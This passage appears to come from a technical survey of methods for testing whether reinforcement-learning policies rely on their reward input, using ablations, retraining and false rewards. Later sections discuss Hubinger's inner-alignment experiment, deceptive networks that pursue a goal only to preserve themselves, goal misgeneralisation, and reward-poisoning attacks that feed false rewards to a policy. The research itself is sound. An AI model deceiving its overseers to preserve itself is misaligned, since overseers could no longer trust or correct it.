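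Hooker and Mentch argue that flexible models extrapolate erratically where they have no data. They trained 100 neural networks on an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated inputs, and the networks' predictions diverged more and more with distance from the data.

One alternative is to draw the replacement from its distribution given the other inputs, so that every pair is one that could have occurred. On the lamp machine this does nothing. When the lamp is lit the reward is always 1, so the draw returns the reward that was already there. Hooker and Mentch's formulas make the point exactly for a linear model that gives an input x the weight β. The expected importance is

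2β² Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² with ordinary shuffling, and

2β² Σᵢ var(xᵢ | other inputs) with conditional draws.

When the lamp works, the reward's conditional variance is zero, so the second expression is zero however large β is. A network that depends entirely on the reward would therefore appear not to use it.

The dilemma is less severe when the lamp is less reliable. If the lamp gives the wrong signal on 10% of pulls and the machine pays half the time, all four pairs of signal and reward occur in training, and redrawing the reward conditional on the signal changes it on 18% of pulls. That is enough for a test, although the unchanged pulls dilute the measured effect.

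Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right method for measuring an input's importance depends on what one wants to explain. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body mass index (BMI) as an input. An *interventional* method, which sets inputs independently of one another, gave BMI no importance. An *observational* method, which infers the unknown inputs from the known ones, gave BMI some credit because it correlates with inputs the model did have. They recommend the interventional method for explaining the model itself, but prefer the observational one for problems like finding the genes behind a drug response, where the model is only a tool.

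On the lamp machine, a network that follows the lamp outputs 1 for "repeat" and 0 for "switch". Its average output is 0.5 if the two training pairs are equally common, and its output after a paid pull is 1. The Shapley value, which both methods compute, divides this rise of 0.5 between the lamp and the reward by revealing them one at a time and averaging over both orders. Under the observational method, revealing either input also reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and each input averages 0.25. The reward therefore gets as much credit as the lamp, even though the network doesn't respond to it. The interventional method gives 0.5 to the lamp and nothing to the reward.

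The interventional method therefore seems right for testing whether a network uses its reward input. The experiment needs the unseen pair because nothing else separates the four rules for the lamp machine. Hooker and Mentch object to extrapolation because they want to learn which inputs matter in the world, whereas an experimenter studying the network itself wants to know how it extrapolates.

Part of their objection still holds, though. A network may react to (1, 0) because the pair is unusual, not because the reward is low. The direction of the change helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations. A network that follows the reward should switch levers on (1, 0), while one that is only disrupted by the unusual pair might move towards choosing each lever equally often.

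The wider dispute is unresolved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists advocates on both sides, including some who object that interventional methods give implausibly large importance to highly correlated inputs. According to Beechey and colleagues, researchers who earlier applied attribution to reinforcement learning used a standard software package that treats inputs as independent, so they evaluated policies on unseen combinations of inputs, perhaps unintentionally.

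Even a clear response to (1, 0), the input produced by setting the reward to 0 after a rewarded pull, only narrows the four rules to two. Networks that follow the reward or require both signals switch levers, while networks that follow the lamp or accept either signal repeat the same lever. Running more episodes with the same replacement would not separate the rules within each pair.

### A reward ablation in gridworlds and mazes

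Fang and Rajan ran a frozen ablation on tasks where the observation contains no cue to the goal. The context of their three-layer transformer holds each transition, including its reward, as a single token. Each state is a list of ten random numbers that differs between environments. The transitions come from a mostly random walk that does not depend on reward, so neither the states nor the actions reveal the goal. Reward is the only evidence of the goal's location, so a policy needs it to reach the goal reliably.

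Fang and Rajan set the reward to 0 in every transition of the context and changed nothing else, which makes this a replay experiment. Most transitions have a reward of 0, so the policy often received this value in training. But a long walk through a grid of 25 squares probably visits nearly all of them, and a context with no reward on any of those visits would have been rare in training.

Fang and Rajan then measured how similar the network's internal activity was for every pair of possible current states, and scored how well these similarities matched the number of moves between the states in the environment. After 250 transitions in a gridworld, the score was largely the same with and without rewards. In tree-shaped mazes, it changed noticeably. Fang and Rajan are cautious about the maze result because two-dimensional plots of the activity kept their branching layout without rewards, and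 the score may be a poor measure of such a coarse layout. They also noticed that rewards sometimes pushed the goal's representation away from those of the other states.

The gridworld result does not establish that the policy relies on its observations and hardly at all on reward, because the similarity score measures the network's internal map. The network can build that map from the transitions alone, since they show which state follows which. But choosing an action also requires knowing where the goal is. Two contexts with the same walk and with goals in opposite corners could produce nearly the same map and call for opposite actions.

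#### Decoding, gradients and masking

Fang and Rajan's explanation of the gridworld policy does depend on the goal. They propose that the network arranges the states on a plane, computes the angle from the current state to the goal, and moves in that direction. To test this, they trained linear decoders, which are regressions that predict a quantity from the activity in one layer, and evaluated them on environments not used to train the decoders. By the second layer, the decoders could predict the agent's position to within one square, and the angle to the goal with high accuracy, from the activity at the current state's token. They could also predict both from the tokens for past transitions.

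Because only the reward identifies the goal, decoding the angle from that token is good evidence that reward information has reached it. It doesn't show that the action depends on the angle. A stronger test would be to run the same decoder on the contexts without rewards, where it should fail, and check whether the actions also change.

They also decoded the value of each state, defined as γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the goal and γ is a number below one. This worked in gridworlds, but it worked better when d was the straight-line distance, even though the agent can't move diagonally. They took this as a sign that the network had learned the geometry rather than a table of values. In mazes, they could decode values only within two or three steps of the goal.

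A second method, *integrated gradients*, assigns each input xᵢ a share of the output by comparing the real input with a baseline x′:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average gradient of the output with respect to xᵢ on the way from x′ to x).

Transitions near the current state and near the goal received high scores, and those in between received low ones. Fang and Rajan took this, together with the masking results below, as evidence against step-by-step planning. The scores are not evidence about the reward's influence, because the baseline was the same context with only the actions set to zero, which left each reward identical in the baseline and the real input. The first factor of every reward's score is therefore zero, and so is the score, however much the network depends on the reward. Measuring the reward's share would require a baseline with different rewards.

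Attention masking is closer to an ablation. Fang and Rajan stopped the current state's token from attending to past transitions that involved a particular state, one layer at a time, and measured the rise in loss. In gridworlds, the loss rose only when they masked attention in the second layer, and only for transitions near the current state or the goal. This fits the proposed strategy, but each masked token contained two states, an action and a reward, so masking it can't separate the reward's influence from that of the observation.

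#### What the policy did without rewards

Fang and Rajan also checked the transformer's actions in the mazes. The test maze is a full binary tree with 127 states, and the goal is one of its 64 end points. The best action is to move up towards the root, except at the six states on the path from the root to the goal, where the agent must choose left or right. With all rewards set to 0, the transformer defaulted to moving up whenever it was not at the root.

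Moving up is the correct action at 121 of the 127 states. If all states are weighted equally, removing the reward could therefore lower accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. In a rollout, the ablated policy would climb to the root and have no evidence about which of the 64 end points holds the reward. A loss averaged over replayed states would make the reward look nearly irrelevant, even though the task can't be done reliably without it.

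The maze results also show why the reward should be replaced at the input. Fang and Rajan found that the last layer could choose correctly while attending only to past transitions that involved the current state, as long as those transitions lay on the path between the root and the goal. They could also decode from a transition's token whether the transition lay on that path. The earlier layers seem to mark these transitions, partly by working outwards from the reward. So by the last layer, the reward has already influenced tokens whose own reward was 0, and masking only the rewarded transitions at that layer would leave most of its influence in place.

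### Ablating the observation too

If removing the reward changes nothing, the policy may be relying on the observation, but there are other possible explanations. An experimenter can narrow them down by ablating the observation alone, then both inputs together. On the lamp machine, with 0 as the replacement, the networks respond to a paid pull as follows.

| The network repeats its lever if | Reward set to 0 | Lamp set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
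|---|---|---|---|
| the reward is 1 | switches | repeats | switches |
| the lamp is on | repeats | switches | switches |
| either is 1 | repeats | repeats | switches |
| both are 1 | switches | switches | switches |
| always (it copies its last action) | repeats | repeats | repeats |

The first two columns separate the four original rules, because ablating the lamp supplies the other unseen pair, (0, 1). They don't separate the third network, which accepts either signal, from the fifth, which copies its last action. Removing one signal doesn't affect the third network, so the two single ablations would make it look as though it ignored both. Only the joint ablation distinguishes the two networks.

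This control is harder to do well when the observation is a camera image instead of a lamp. Blanking the whole image would disable most policies and show little about the reward. A better control alters only the part of the image that duplicates the reward, such as a score display, if the experimenter can find it.

#### Policies that need neither input

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found ordinary game-playing policies that resemble the case in the last row of the table. They trained recurrent networks, with the screen as input, on deterministic versions of seven Atari games, where the same moves always have the same results. They then converted each network into a finite-state machine, typically with hundreds or thousands of states, by rounding its memory and its screen features to discrete values. At some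 of these states, which they call *decision points*, the next state depended on the screen.

The procedure deleted the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the rarest, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. It kept each deletion that did not lower the score. In all seven games, it removed every decision point without lowering the score. Pong stayed at 21 points and Breakout at 404. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. Each machine was reduced to a fixed sequence of moves that made no use of the screen. Policies trained with a second algorithm gave the same result.

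Most of the original machines responded to the screen. One machine for Pong chose between branches based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A map of the pixels that influenced this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play, but the machine could have won by taking the same branch every round.

The results were different on three control tasks with random variation. Danesh and colleagues could not prune the last two decision points in pole balancing or in swinging up a jointed arm. In a simulated moon landing, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points. On versions of the Atari games with added randomness, the method's results were unclear because different episodes produced mostly separate states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their conversion may have been inadequate there, or that the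 networks may have stored many fixed sequences and matched each new screen to the nearest one.

A policy with a reward input could learn a fixed sequence of actions in the same way. In a deterministic environment, an unchanged return after the reward input is removed is therefore weak evidence that the policy now relies on its observations. Researchers can test for a fixed sequence by randomising the starting conditions, or by feeding the policy the observations and rewards from a different episode and checking whether it still takes its usual actions in the usual order.

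The pruning experiment also limits what a fall in return can show. Danesh and colleagues redirected each machine into states that it often visited, whereas blanking an input can push a network into states that it has never been in. Some of these networks might well have played badly with a blank screen, even though a fixed list of moves was enough for a full score. A policy that collapses when its reward input is removed relied on that input, but the task might be just as easy for a network that had never received the reward. Testing this requires training such a network.

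## Training a second policy without the reward

A *retraining ablation* compares the original policy with one that never receives the reward input, either in training or afterwards. The retrained network has the same architecture, number of training steps and settings, and the learning algorithm still uses the training reward to update its weights. The result is a difference in average return,

Δ = J(with the reward input) − J(without it).

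The easiest way to keep the two architectures identical is to leave the reward input in place and set it to 0 throughout the second policy's training. The second policy can't learn to treat this 0 as a failed pull, because it never receives any other value there. The two training runs still soon diverge, because policies that act differently collect different experience. Experimenters therefore train several copies of each policy and compare Δ with the variation between copies.

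Δ measures whether the task requires the reward input, at least for this architecture and amount of training, not whether the original network uses that input. On the machine with a working lamp, the retrained policy learns to read the lamp and earns 99.5 in 100 pulls. The original network also earns 99.5 whichever of the four rules it follows, so Δ is zero for all four.

A large Δ can be indirect evidence that the original network uses the reward. When there is no lamp, no policy that ignores the reward can average more than 50, so a network that averages 99.5 must be using it. This argument needs a limit that holds for every policy that ignores the reward. A retrained network's score of 50 doesn't establish that limit, because the network may just have trained badly. It is safer to derive the limit from the rules of the environment and use the retrained network as a check.

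Blanking the reward input to the original network, with its weights frozen, helps to interpret a small Δ. If this ruins the original policy while the retrained one does well, the original relied on an input that the task doesn't need. A redundant reward might also help a network during training even if the finished network no longer depends on it. Blanking the reward would then do little harm, but a network trained without it would perform worse.

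### A task where the reward is the only clue

In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy without the reward, in an environment where they expected it to fail. MAMBA builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that trains a *world model*. This recurrent network compresses the history into a vector and uses it to predict the next observation and reward. The policy chooses its actions from the same vector. MAMBA adds the latest reward and the time step to each observation, so the reward reaches the policy through the world model.

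The environment, Rooms-3, is a row of three 3 × 3 rooms joined by corridors. Each room has a goal in one corner, chosen at random for each task, and the agent must visit the goals from left to right. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for any other step. The first two goals give a reward only once per episode, but the last gives one for every step the agent stays there. The agent then plays the same layout again, so a good policy is to search the corners in the first episode and go straight to the goals in the second. Apart from the reward and the time step, the agent observes only its own coordinates.

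The return was 156.2 ± 1.7 with the reward in the observation and 11.5 ± 1.4 without it (means and standard deviations over four training runs). This difference is much larger than the differences between training methods. In the same environment, *RL²* scored 108.0 and *VariBAD* 158.7, both with access to the reward.

Rimon and colleagues ran this test to confirm that an agent without the reward can't tell the tasks apart. The coordinates are the same wherever the goals are, so no policy that ignores the reward can find out where to wait in the last room. It could still follow a fixed route past every corner and then stop in one corner of the last room. That corner holds the goal a quarter of the time, which gives an average of

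0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175

per step, compared with 1 for a policy that knows the right corner. Something like this may explain why the return without reward was above zero.

Here the limit comes from the environment's design, so the score of 156.2 is good evidence that MAMBA's policy uses the reward. The ablation doesn't show which rewards matter or how they change the policy's actions. It also provides little evidence about environments where the observation contains some clue to the goal.

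### Proxies for the missing input

A retrained network may do well because it can infer the missing input from the others. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) studied a policy that repeatedly chooses between letting a fast network act and spending time on a planner. They removed an uncertainty score rather than a reward. The score measures how uncertain a group of four fast networks is about the next move. The policy also receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three values.

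Labiosa and Hanna trained the policy with and without the score in five environments, using 30 random seeds. The returns are negative because they count the time spent on planning and acting.

| Environment | All inputs | Without the score | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −73.9 | 204% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −16.1 | 32% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −25.0 | 30% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −27.9 | 11% |
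| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 | 4% |

They describe the loss as substantial only in Box Push, a puzzle where a wrong push can be irreversible, and Fetch, which uses a robot arm. For Maze, DoorKey and Navigation, they suggest that the policy learned a proxy for uncertainty from the history and the distance. This is plausible, since a distance that has stopped shrinking suggests that the fast network is failing. But the proportional loss in Maze was nearly as large as in Fetch, so the proxy seems to have worked well only in DoorKey and Navigation.

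The proxy is also still a conjecture, because Labiosa and Hanna removed only one kind of input at a time. For example, removing the history alone did not reduce performance in Maze, but that policy still had the uncertainty score. A better test would remove both and check whether performance drops by more than the two separate drops combined.

In another of their ablations, removing the distance to the goal in Box Push improved the return from −24.3 to −20.9. An ideal policy can't do worse with an extra input, because it could ignore that input, so the improvement must come from the training. A small Δ for a reward input could likewise reflect how easily each network trains.

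#### When the proxy disappears

Whether a proxy is available can depend on which policy collected the data. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built MetaSTAR, which summarises past experience into a description of the current task and gives it to the policy as an input. They trained it with and without the previous reward in that experience. The experience came from recordings of other policies in the offline tests, while the agent collected its own in the online tests.

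In one task, a point on a plane receives a reward only when it is within 0.2 of a hidden goal on a half-circle of radius 1. Leaving out the reward made little difference offline but made online adaptation substantially worse, probably because the recorded policies had already learned to reach the goal. Their paths therefore reveal where it is, much as the running robots' movements did in Li and colleagues' study, while the path of an agent still searching for the goal does not. In another task, where a simulated runner has to match an unknown target speed, leaving out the reward reduced performance offline and reduced it more online.

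Qian and colleagues' ablation may remove a training target as well as an input, though. MetaSTAR's world model learns partly by reconstructing its observations, which include the previous reward, so removing that reward would also remove part of what the model learns to reconstruct. This may cause some of the damage. Dreamer, on which MAMBA is based, has a separate loss term for predicting the next reward, so removing the reward from the observation shouldn't remove the target for that prediction.

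Designers can also deliberately supply a substitute for the reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses preference labels instead of reward values, both to train in-context policies and when those policies act. Labels for whole trajectories worked less well than labels for single steps, but one of the methods still significantly outperformed the policies that had produced the low- and medium-quality data. These policies can do without a reward input because the labels carry some of the same information, and they would presumably do much worse without either.

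### Memory and the value of a reward

A reward input may be of little use to a network without memory. Dasgupta and colleagues included a memoryless baseline that received the same observation, last action and last reward as their recurrent agents. At the last step of each episode, the environment set one of four visible variables to −5 and flagged it in the observation. The agent then chose a variable and received its value as the reward.

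Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the flagged variable earns about 0. The memoryless baseline averaged 0.080. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, it avoided the flagged variable and otherwise chose roughly at random, so it was following the observation. One of the recurrent agents with the same three inputs earned significantly more than the best strategy based on correlations alone.

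The baseline had access to the last reward and gained nothing from it. But the earlier rewards in this task gave no evidence about the variables, so the baseline mainly lacked a record of earlier observations.

The two-lever machine shows the effect of memory on an informative reward. Suppose there is no lamp, the good lever pays on 80% of pulls and the bad lever pays on 20%. Over 100 pulls,

- a policy with no reward input earns 50 on average;
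- a policy that receives only its last action and reward can repeat a lever that paid and switch otherwise, which earns 67.8;
- the best policy with a full memory earns about 79.2.

Δ is therefore about 18 for the network without memory and 29 for the one with memory, although the reward and the task are the same.

The last action matters for similar reasons. *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) compares four sets of inputs to a recurrent encoder: the observation alone, with the last action, with the reward, and with both. Using all three inputs improved performance. Such comparisons can show whether the reward helps by itself or only together with the action that produced it.

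### Changing how the original policy trains

An experimenter who controls the original policy's training can prepare the policy for a later ablation. The methods below all make the altered inputs more like those the policy encounters in training, but they also change the resulting network.

#### Random masking

*Random masking* replaces the reward input in some training examples with a null value that means "no reward given". *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) does this in image generation by randomly discarding the condition, such as the type of object to draw, so that one network learns to work both with and without it. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies. With probability 0.1, it replaces the 64 tokens that encode the observation with 64 learned null tokens. The same procedure would work for a reward.

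A learned null value solves the problem of what to put in the reward's place, but simpler versions don't always solve it. The training loss in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the condition by a random b, equal to 0 or 1, so a dropped condition becomes zero. On the lamp machine, a dropped reward would be indistinguishable from a pull with a reward of zero.

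*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explains why masking has to happen during training, in a study that masks past states instead of rewards. A model that has never received a mask has to extrapolate when it meets one. With random masking, it can learn the correct average over the values that the mask might be hiding. For a policy that learns by imitation, the corresponding average is

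π(a | o, ∅) = Σᵣ P(r | o) π(a | o, r),

where ∅ is the null value and o includes the history.

On the lamp machine this sum has only one term, because the lamp determines the reward. The policy should therefore act the same way with and without the mask. But when the reward is present, the policy may still follow it without using the lamp. So masking tests whether the task needs the reward, using a single network, but no longer shows which signal the network uses when it has both. Masking also forces the network to learn to use the lamp, which an ordinary network that follows the reward might never have learned to do.

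The masking also has to match the later ablation. If each reward is masked independently with probability 0.1, ten consecutive rewards are all masked about once in ten billion times, so removing every reward would still be unfamiliar to the policy. Masking all the rewards in some training episodes avoids this.

Dropping an input carries a further risk when the policy learns by acting, because the policy's choices affect its later training data. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) warns that this could affect the stability of training in unexpected ways, and includes runs that drop the input and runs that keep it to check.

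A stronger method is to penalise the network when its output changes with a chosen input. *Masked IRL* (2025) does this for networks that learn a reward function from demonstrations and language, penalising sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the state. Giving the network the language instruction without this penalty was not enough, because it could still overfit to spurious correlations. A similar penalty on a policy's reward input would push the policy to ignore the reward. The result would be much like that of a retraining ablation, and we would learn just as little about the original network.

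#### Added noise

Adding random noise to the reward input during training makes values like 0.5 familiar, so replacing the reward with its mean is less disruptive later. But it also pushes the network towards the lamp. Suppose a linear network with output w_r · r + w_o · o + b trains on a squared-error loss. Independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² on the reward input adds

σ² w_r²

to the expected loss. With a working lamp, the rest of the loss depends only on the sum w_r + w_o. The total loss is therefore lowest when w_r is zero and the lamp's weight makes up the whole sum. Noise on the lamp instead would push the network towards the reward.

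#### An unreliable lamp

Suppose the lamp is right on only 80% of pulls during training. All four pairs of lamp and reward now occur, so setting the reward to 0 while the lamp is on no longer creates an unfamiliar input. The four rules are also no longer equally good. Following the reward is always right. Requiring at least one signal is wrong on one of the two mismatched pairs, requiring both signals is wrong on the other, and following the lamp is wrong on both pairs.

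Training therefore favours a network that follows the reward. Such a network is easier to understand, but it may behave differently from one trained with a perfect lamp. Déletang and colleagues' two maze agents differed in this way, and someone who studied only the agent that went to the pill would not have learned that the other followed the floor.

An unreliable lamp doesn't necessarily make the reward much more valuable, either. A policy with memory can combine the lamp's signals from several pulls, much as Labiosa and Hanna's policy may have used its history. The best policy without the reward then pulls the bad lever only about 1.4 times per episode on average. The fault has to last for the reward to matter. For example, the lamp could be wired backwards for the whole episode in 20% of episodes, so that repeated pulls give no further evidence about which lever is good.

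These are the best average returns over 100 pulls for policies with memory, when the good lever always pays:

| Machine | With the reward input | Without it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working lamp | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Lamp wrong on 20% of pulls | 99.5 | 98.6 | 0.9 |
| Lamp backwards in 20% of episodes | 99.5 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| No lamp | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

Variation between training runs could easily hide a difference of 0.9. An experimenter might then conclude that the lamp duplicates the reward, even though the lamp is wrong on one pull in five.

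## Giving the policy false rewards

When a network receives both a lamp signal and a reward, we can't tell which one it follows from its score, or from the score of a second network trained without the reward. The direct way to find out is to make the two signals disagree. A *counterfactual reward* is a reward input set to a specific value other than the one that occurred, while the observation, the last action and the memory stay the same. A frozen ablation can create the same inputs, but its purpose is to make the reward uninformative, whereas a counterfactual reward should have a definite meaning, such as "that pull paid", so that each explanation of the network predicts a particular action.

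### Changing one reward

With a recurrent policy, the experimenter lets an episode run normally up to some step and saves the hidden state h. The policy then computes its next action twice from the same h, once with the real reward r and once with a false reward r′. The effect on an action a is

E(a) = π(a | o, aₜ₋₁, r′, h) − π(a | o, aₜ₋₁, r, h).

With a transformer, the experimenter changes the latest reward token. To make the last reward look larger by 1 to a decision transformer without changing the current target, the experimenter adds 1 to every earlier return-to-go.

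On the lamp machine, a false reward of 0 after a rewarded pull gives the network a lit lamp and no reward, and a false reward of 1 after an unrewarded pull gives it a dark lamp and a reward. Neither pair occurred in training, and the experimenter can produce both by changing only the reward, which helps when the lamp is a few pixels in a camera image. In this table, 1 means that the network repeats its last lever and 0 means that it switches.

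| The network repeats its lever if | Lamp on, reward 1 | Lamp on, reward 0 | Lamp off, reward 1 | Lamp off, reward 0 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reward is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the lamp is on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The two middle pairs together identify each rule, since no two rows match on both, but neither pair is enough alone. The experimenter still needs the two ordinary pairs as a check, because a network that always copies its last action differs from the "either" network only when the lamp is off and the reward is 0.

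The last column measures whether the reward's effect depends on the lamp. If f(o, r) is the probability of repeating the lever, the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction between the two signals is zero when the reward has the same effect, including no effect, whether the lamp is on or off. It is −1 when either signal alone is enough, and +1 when both are needed. Distinguishing the reward-follower from the lamp-follower also requires the reward's average effect over the two lamp states, which is 1 for the reward-follower, 0 for the lamp-follower and ½ for the two networks that combine the signals.

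Real networks output probabilities between 0 and 1, which can make the interaction misleading. Suppose a network computes x = 4r + 4o + b and repeats its lever with probability f = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With b = −2, the four probabilities are 0.998, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.119, and the interaction is −0.64. With b = −6, it is +0.64. The first network looks like "either" and the second like "both", yet they give the two signals the same weights and differ only in their threshold. The interaction is zero for both networks when computed on x, which equals the log-odds log[f/(1 − f)]. Probabilities are therefore the right scale for describing what a network does, but log-odds are better for testing whether it simply adds its inputs.

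A network may settle on a lever after the first payout, so the table needs to be filled in at several points in the episode, including the second pull.

### Changing the whole stream of rewards

An experimenter can also pass every reward through some function before the policy receives it, and let the policy act. The environment goes on paying the true reward, so each episode now has two scores, the true total and the total that the policy was shown. (In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a similar line between the intended reward and the observed reward, which is the one the agent receives.)

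#### Sign flip

The most informative function for the lamp machine is a flip, which shows the policy 1 − r in place of r. If rewards can be negative, the flip shows −r. Kwon and colleagues made this kind of edit in language model prompts. These are the average scores over 100 pulls if the lamp keeps working:

| The network repeats its lever if | True reward | Displayed reward |
|---|---|---|
| the reward is 1 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
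| the lamp is on | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| either is 1 | 50 | 50 |
| both are 1 | 50 | 50 |

The reward-follower does far worse than chance on the true reward, because it leaves the good lever after one pull and then stays on the bad one. Blanking the reward would only have lowered its score to 50. A score well below chance is hard to explain as confusion, so flipping the reward is a stronger test than blanking it. The last two networks can't be told apart by their scores, but they can by their pulls, since the "either" network never changes levers and the "both" network changes every time.

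#### Rescaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a constant if episodes have a fixed length. A policy that only compared rewards with one another would behave the same after either change. But a lamp-machine network with a threshold of 0.5 would treat every payout as a failure if the experimenter divided the rewards by ten. If rescaling the rewards changes the network's behaviour, the network uses the reward and has learned its scale.

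*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where shifting the displayed reward would reveal how a policy uses it. A point moves along a line, and its reward is minus its distance from the origin. Subtracting 1 from every displayed reward doesn't change the best position. But a policy that had learned to treat −1 as meaning "one unit away" would leave the origin whenever it got there, while one that moved in whichever direction raised the reward would settle there.

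#### Delay

Delaying the reward by one step tests whether the network links each payout to the pull that produced it. On the machine without a lamp, a network that repeats its lever after a 1 would respond to the outcome of the pull before last. If its first reward input is 0, it falls into a cycle of three pulls and chooses the good lever on only one of them. The reward values are all familiar to the network, so the poor score comes from their timing.

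#### Noise

Adding noise to the displayed rewards shows how many of them a policy combines. If each displayed reward on that machine has a 20% chance of being wrong, a network that responds only to the latest one earns 79.7 on average, while the best policy with a full memory earns 98.6. A network trained on reliable rewards did not need to learn to average them, so it may well score near 79.7.

Byrd and colleagues ran something close to a noise test, for practical reasons. They trained policies whose only inputs were past rewards and actions. For pole balancing, they then replaced the true reward with another network's estimate from camera images, and the average score fell from 836 to 736. The policy evidently still works with imperfect rewards. But the estimator's errors probably persist while the image looks much the same, unlike the independent noise in the lamp calculation.

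#### Rewards from another episode

For a counterfactual test, the best episode to borrow rewards from is one in which the other lever was good. The experimenter replays those rewards against the original sequence of actions, and each explanation then predicts where the policy should change levers. The borrowed rewards have to vary, as in an ablation.

### The side-channel proposal

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposed using false rewards to study which objective a trained network pursues. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a network to pursue the objective it was trained on, rather than another that happened to earn the same rewards in training. In the proposed experiment, called "reward side-channels", the experimenter gives an agent its previous reward as part of its observation, trains it normally, and alters the displayed reward at test time. The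 experimenter then measures how far the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how far it switches to the new one. Hubinger suggested using a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent could track its return over several steps.

The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives any reward input, as in a retraining ablation. The other receives the *next* reward for every action it could take. On the lamp machine, this agent would get two numbers before each pull and would only have to choose the larger, with no need for memory or inference from past payouts. If this agent follows altered rewards and the agent that receives the previous reward doesn't, the latter may be poor at working out from its last reward which lever to pull.

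Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the displayed reward, or replacing it with another function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network. In the same post, he listed further questions, including what would happen if the agent had to work to get the reward information, and whether architectures that do more planning would respond differently.

In the comments, one reader objected that the contrast between learning goals "internally" and "via reference" to the environment was unclear, because a goal is always represented inside the agent and always refers to things outside it. Hubinger replied by distinguishing *internalisation*, where training writes the goal into the network's weights, from *modelling*, where the network builds a model of the world and its goal refers to something in that model. An agent that had purely internalised its goal should either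 do badly on both rewards or do well on the old one only. With pure modelling, it should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger called the modelling case the interesting one and wanted to know when it could be made to appear.

This account distinguishes two kinds of modelling. In the *corrigible* kind, training has made the network's objective point to what it models. In the *deceptive* kind, the network pursues the modelled objective only to preserve itself. Showing the network an altered reward can't distinguish the two, because either kind of agent could follow the reward it is shown.

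Seven years later, no one seems to have published a run of the whole experiment, with the altered reward, both comparison agents and a score for each reward.

### Problems with the reading

The lamp machine has a counterexample for each outcome. The first outcome is an agent that keeps earning the old reward and ignores the new one, as the lamp-follower does in the flip experiment. Its weights don't specify which lever to pull. It gets that information from the lamp in every episode, so it would choose the bad lever if the lamp were wired backwards. On Hubinger's reading, this agent has internalised its goal, but the experiment shows only that it uses the lamp instead of the reward input to choose a lever. The agent without a reward input helps to expose this. If it also scores 99.5, the observation was sufficient, and no stored goal is needed to explain why the original agent kept earning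 the old reward.

Failure on both rewards is even less informative. The "either" network, the "both" network and a network that copies its last action all score 50 on each reward, though they follow quite different rules. A network might also fail because its computation breaks down on unfamiliar inputs. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the video game with the misplaced coin, defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a case where the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward. An agent that fails at everything doesn't meet that condition. To check for a breakdown, the experimenter could give the network inputs that are just as unusual but don't change the right answer, such as a displayed reward of 1.5 after a paid pull. If these inputs disrupt its choices, its failure under the flip isn't evidence about its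 goals.

The training environment also determines much of the outcome. If the same lever is good in every episode, a network can store that fact in its weights and doesn't need the reward input. If the good lever varies and there is no lamp, a network can do well only by following the reward. An experimenter could therefore get "internalisation" in the first environment and "modelling" in the second from the same architecture and algorithm, and the results would reflect what each task required. It is an open question what networks do when either the reward or the observation would be enough, and the proposal would be most useful for studying that case.

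#### A policy under attack

The closest published experiment comes from security research. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) fed false rewards to a trained policy with fixed weights. Earlier work had mostly corrupted rewards during training. Their policy was a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which holds past transitions and their rewards in its context and has learned to predict the best action for each task.

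The main task was a machine with five levers and 500 pulls per episode. The levers' average payouts lay between 0 and 1. An attacker changed the displayed reward on 40% of pulls by adding an offset that depended on the lever. The offsets were either random or learned by a second algorithm to reduce the policy's true reward, within a limit on their size. The table gives the *regret*, the true payout lost compared with always pulling the best lever. Random pulling would lose about 167. The table includes Thompson sampling, which is designed to use reward, for comparison. The last column shows a DPT that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained further on corrupted rewards.

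| Rewards displayed | DPT | Thompson sampling | DPT retrained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| all true | 11.5 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| random offsets | 37.2 | 34.2 | 38.7 |
| offsets learned against DPT | 59.4 | 97.7 | 24.8 |

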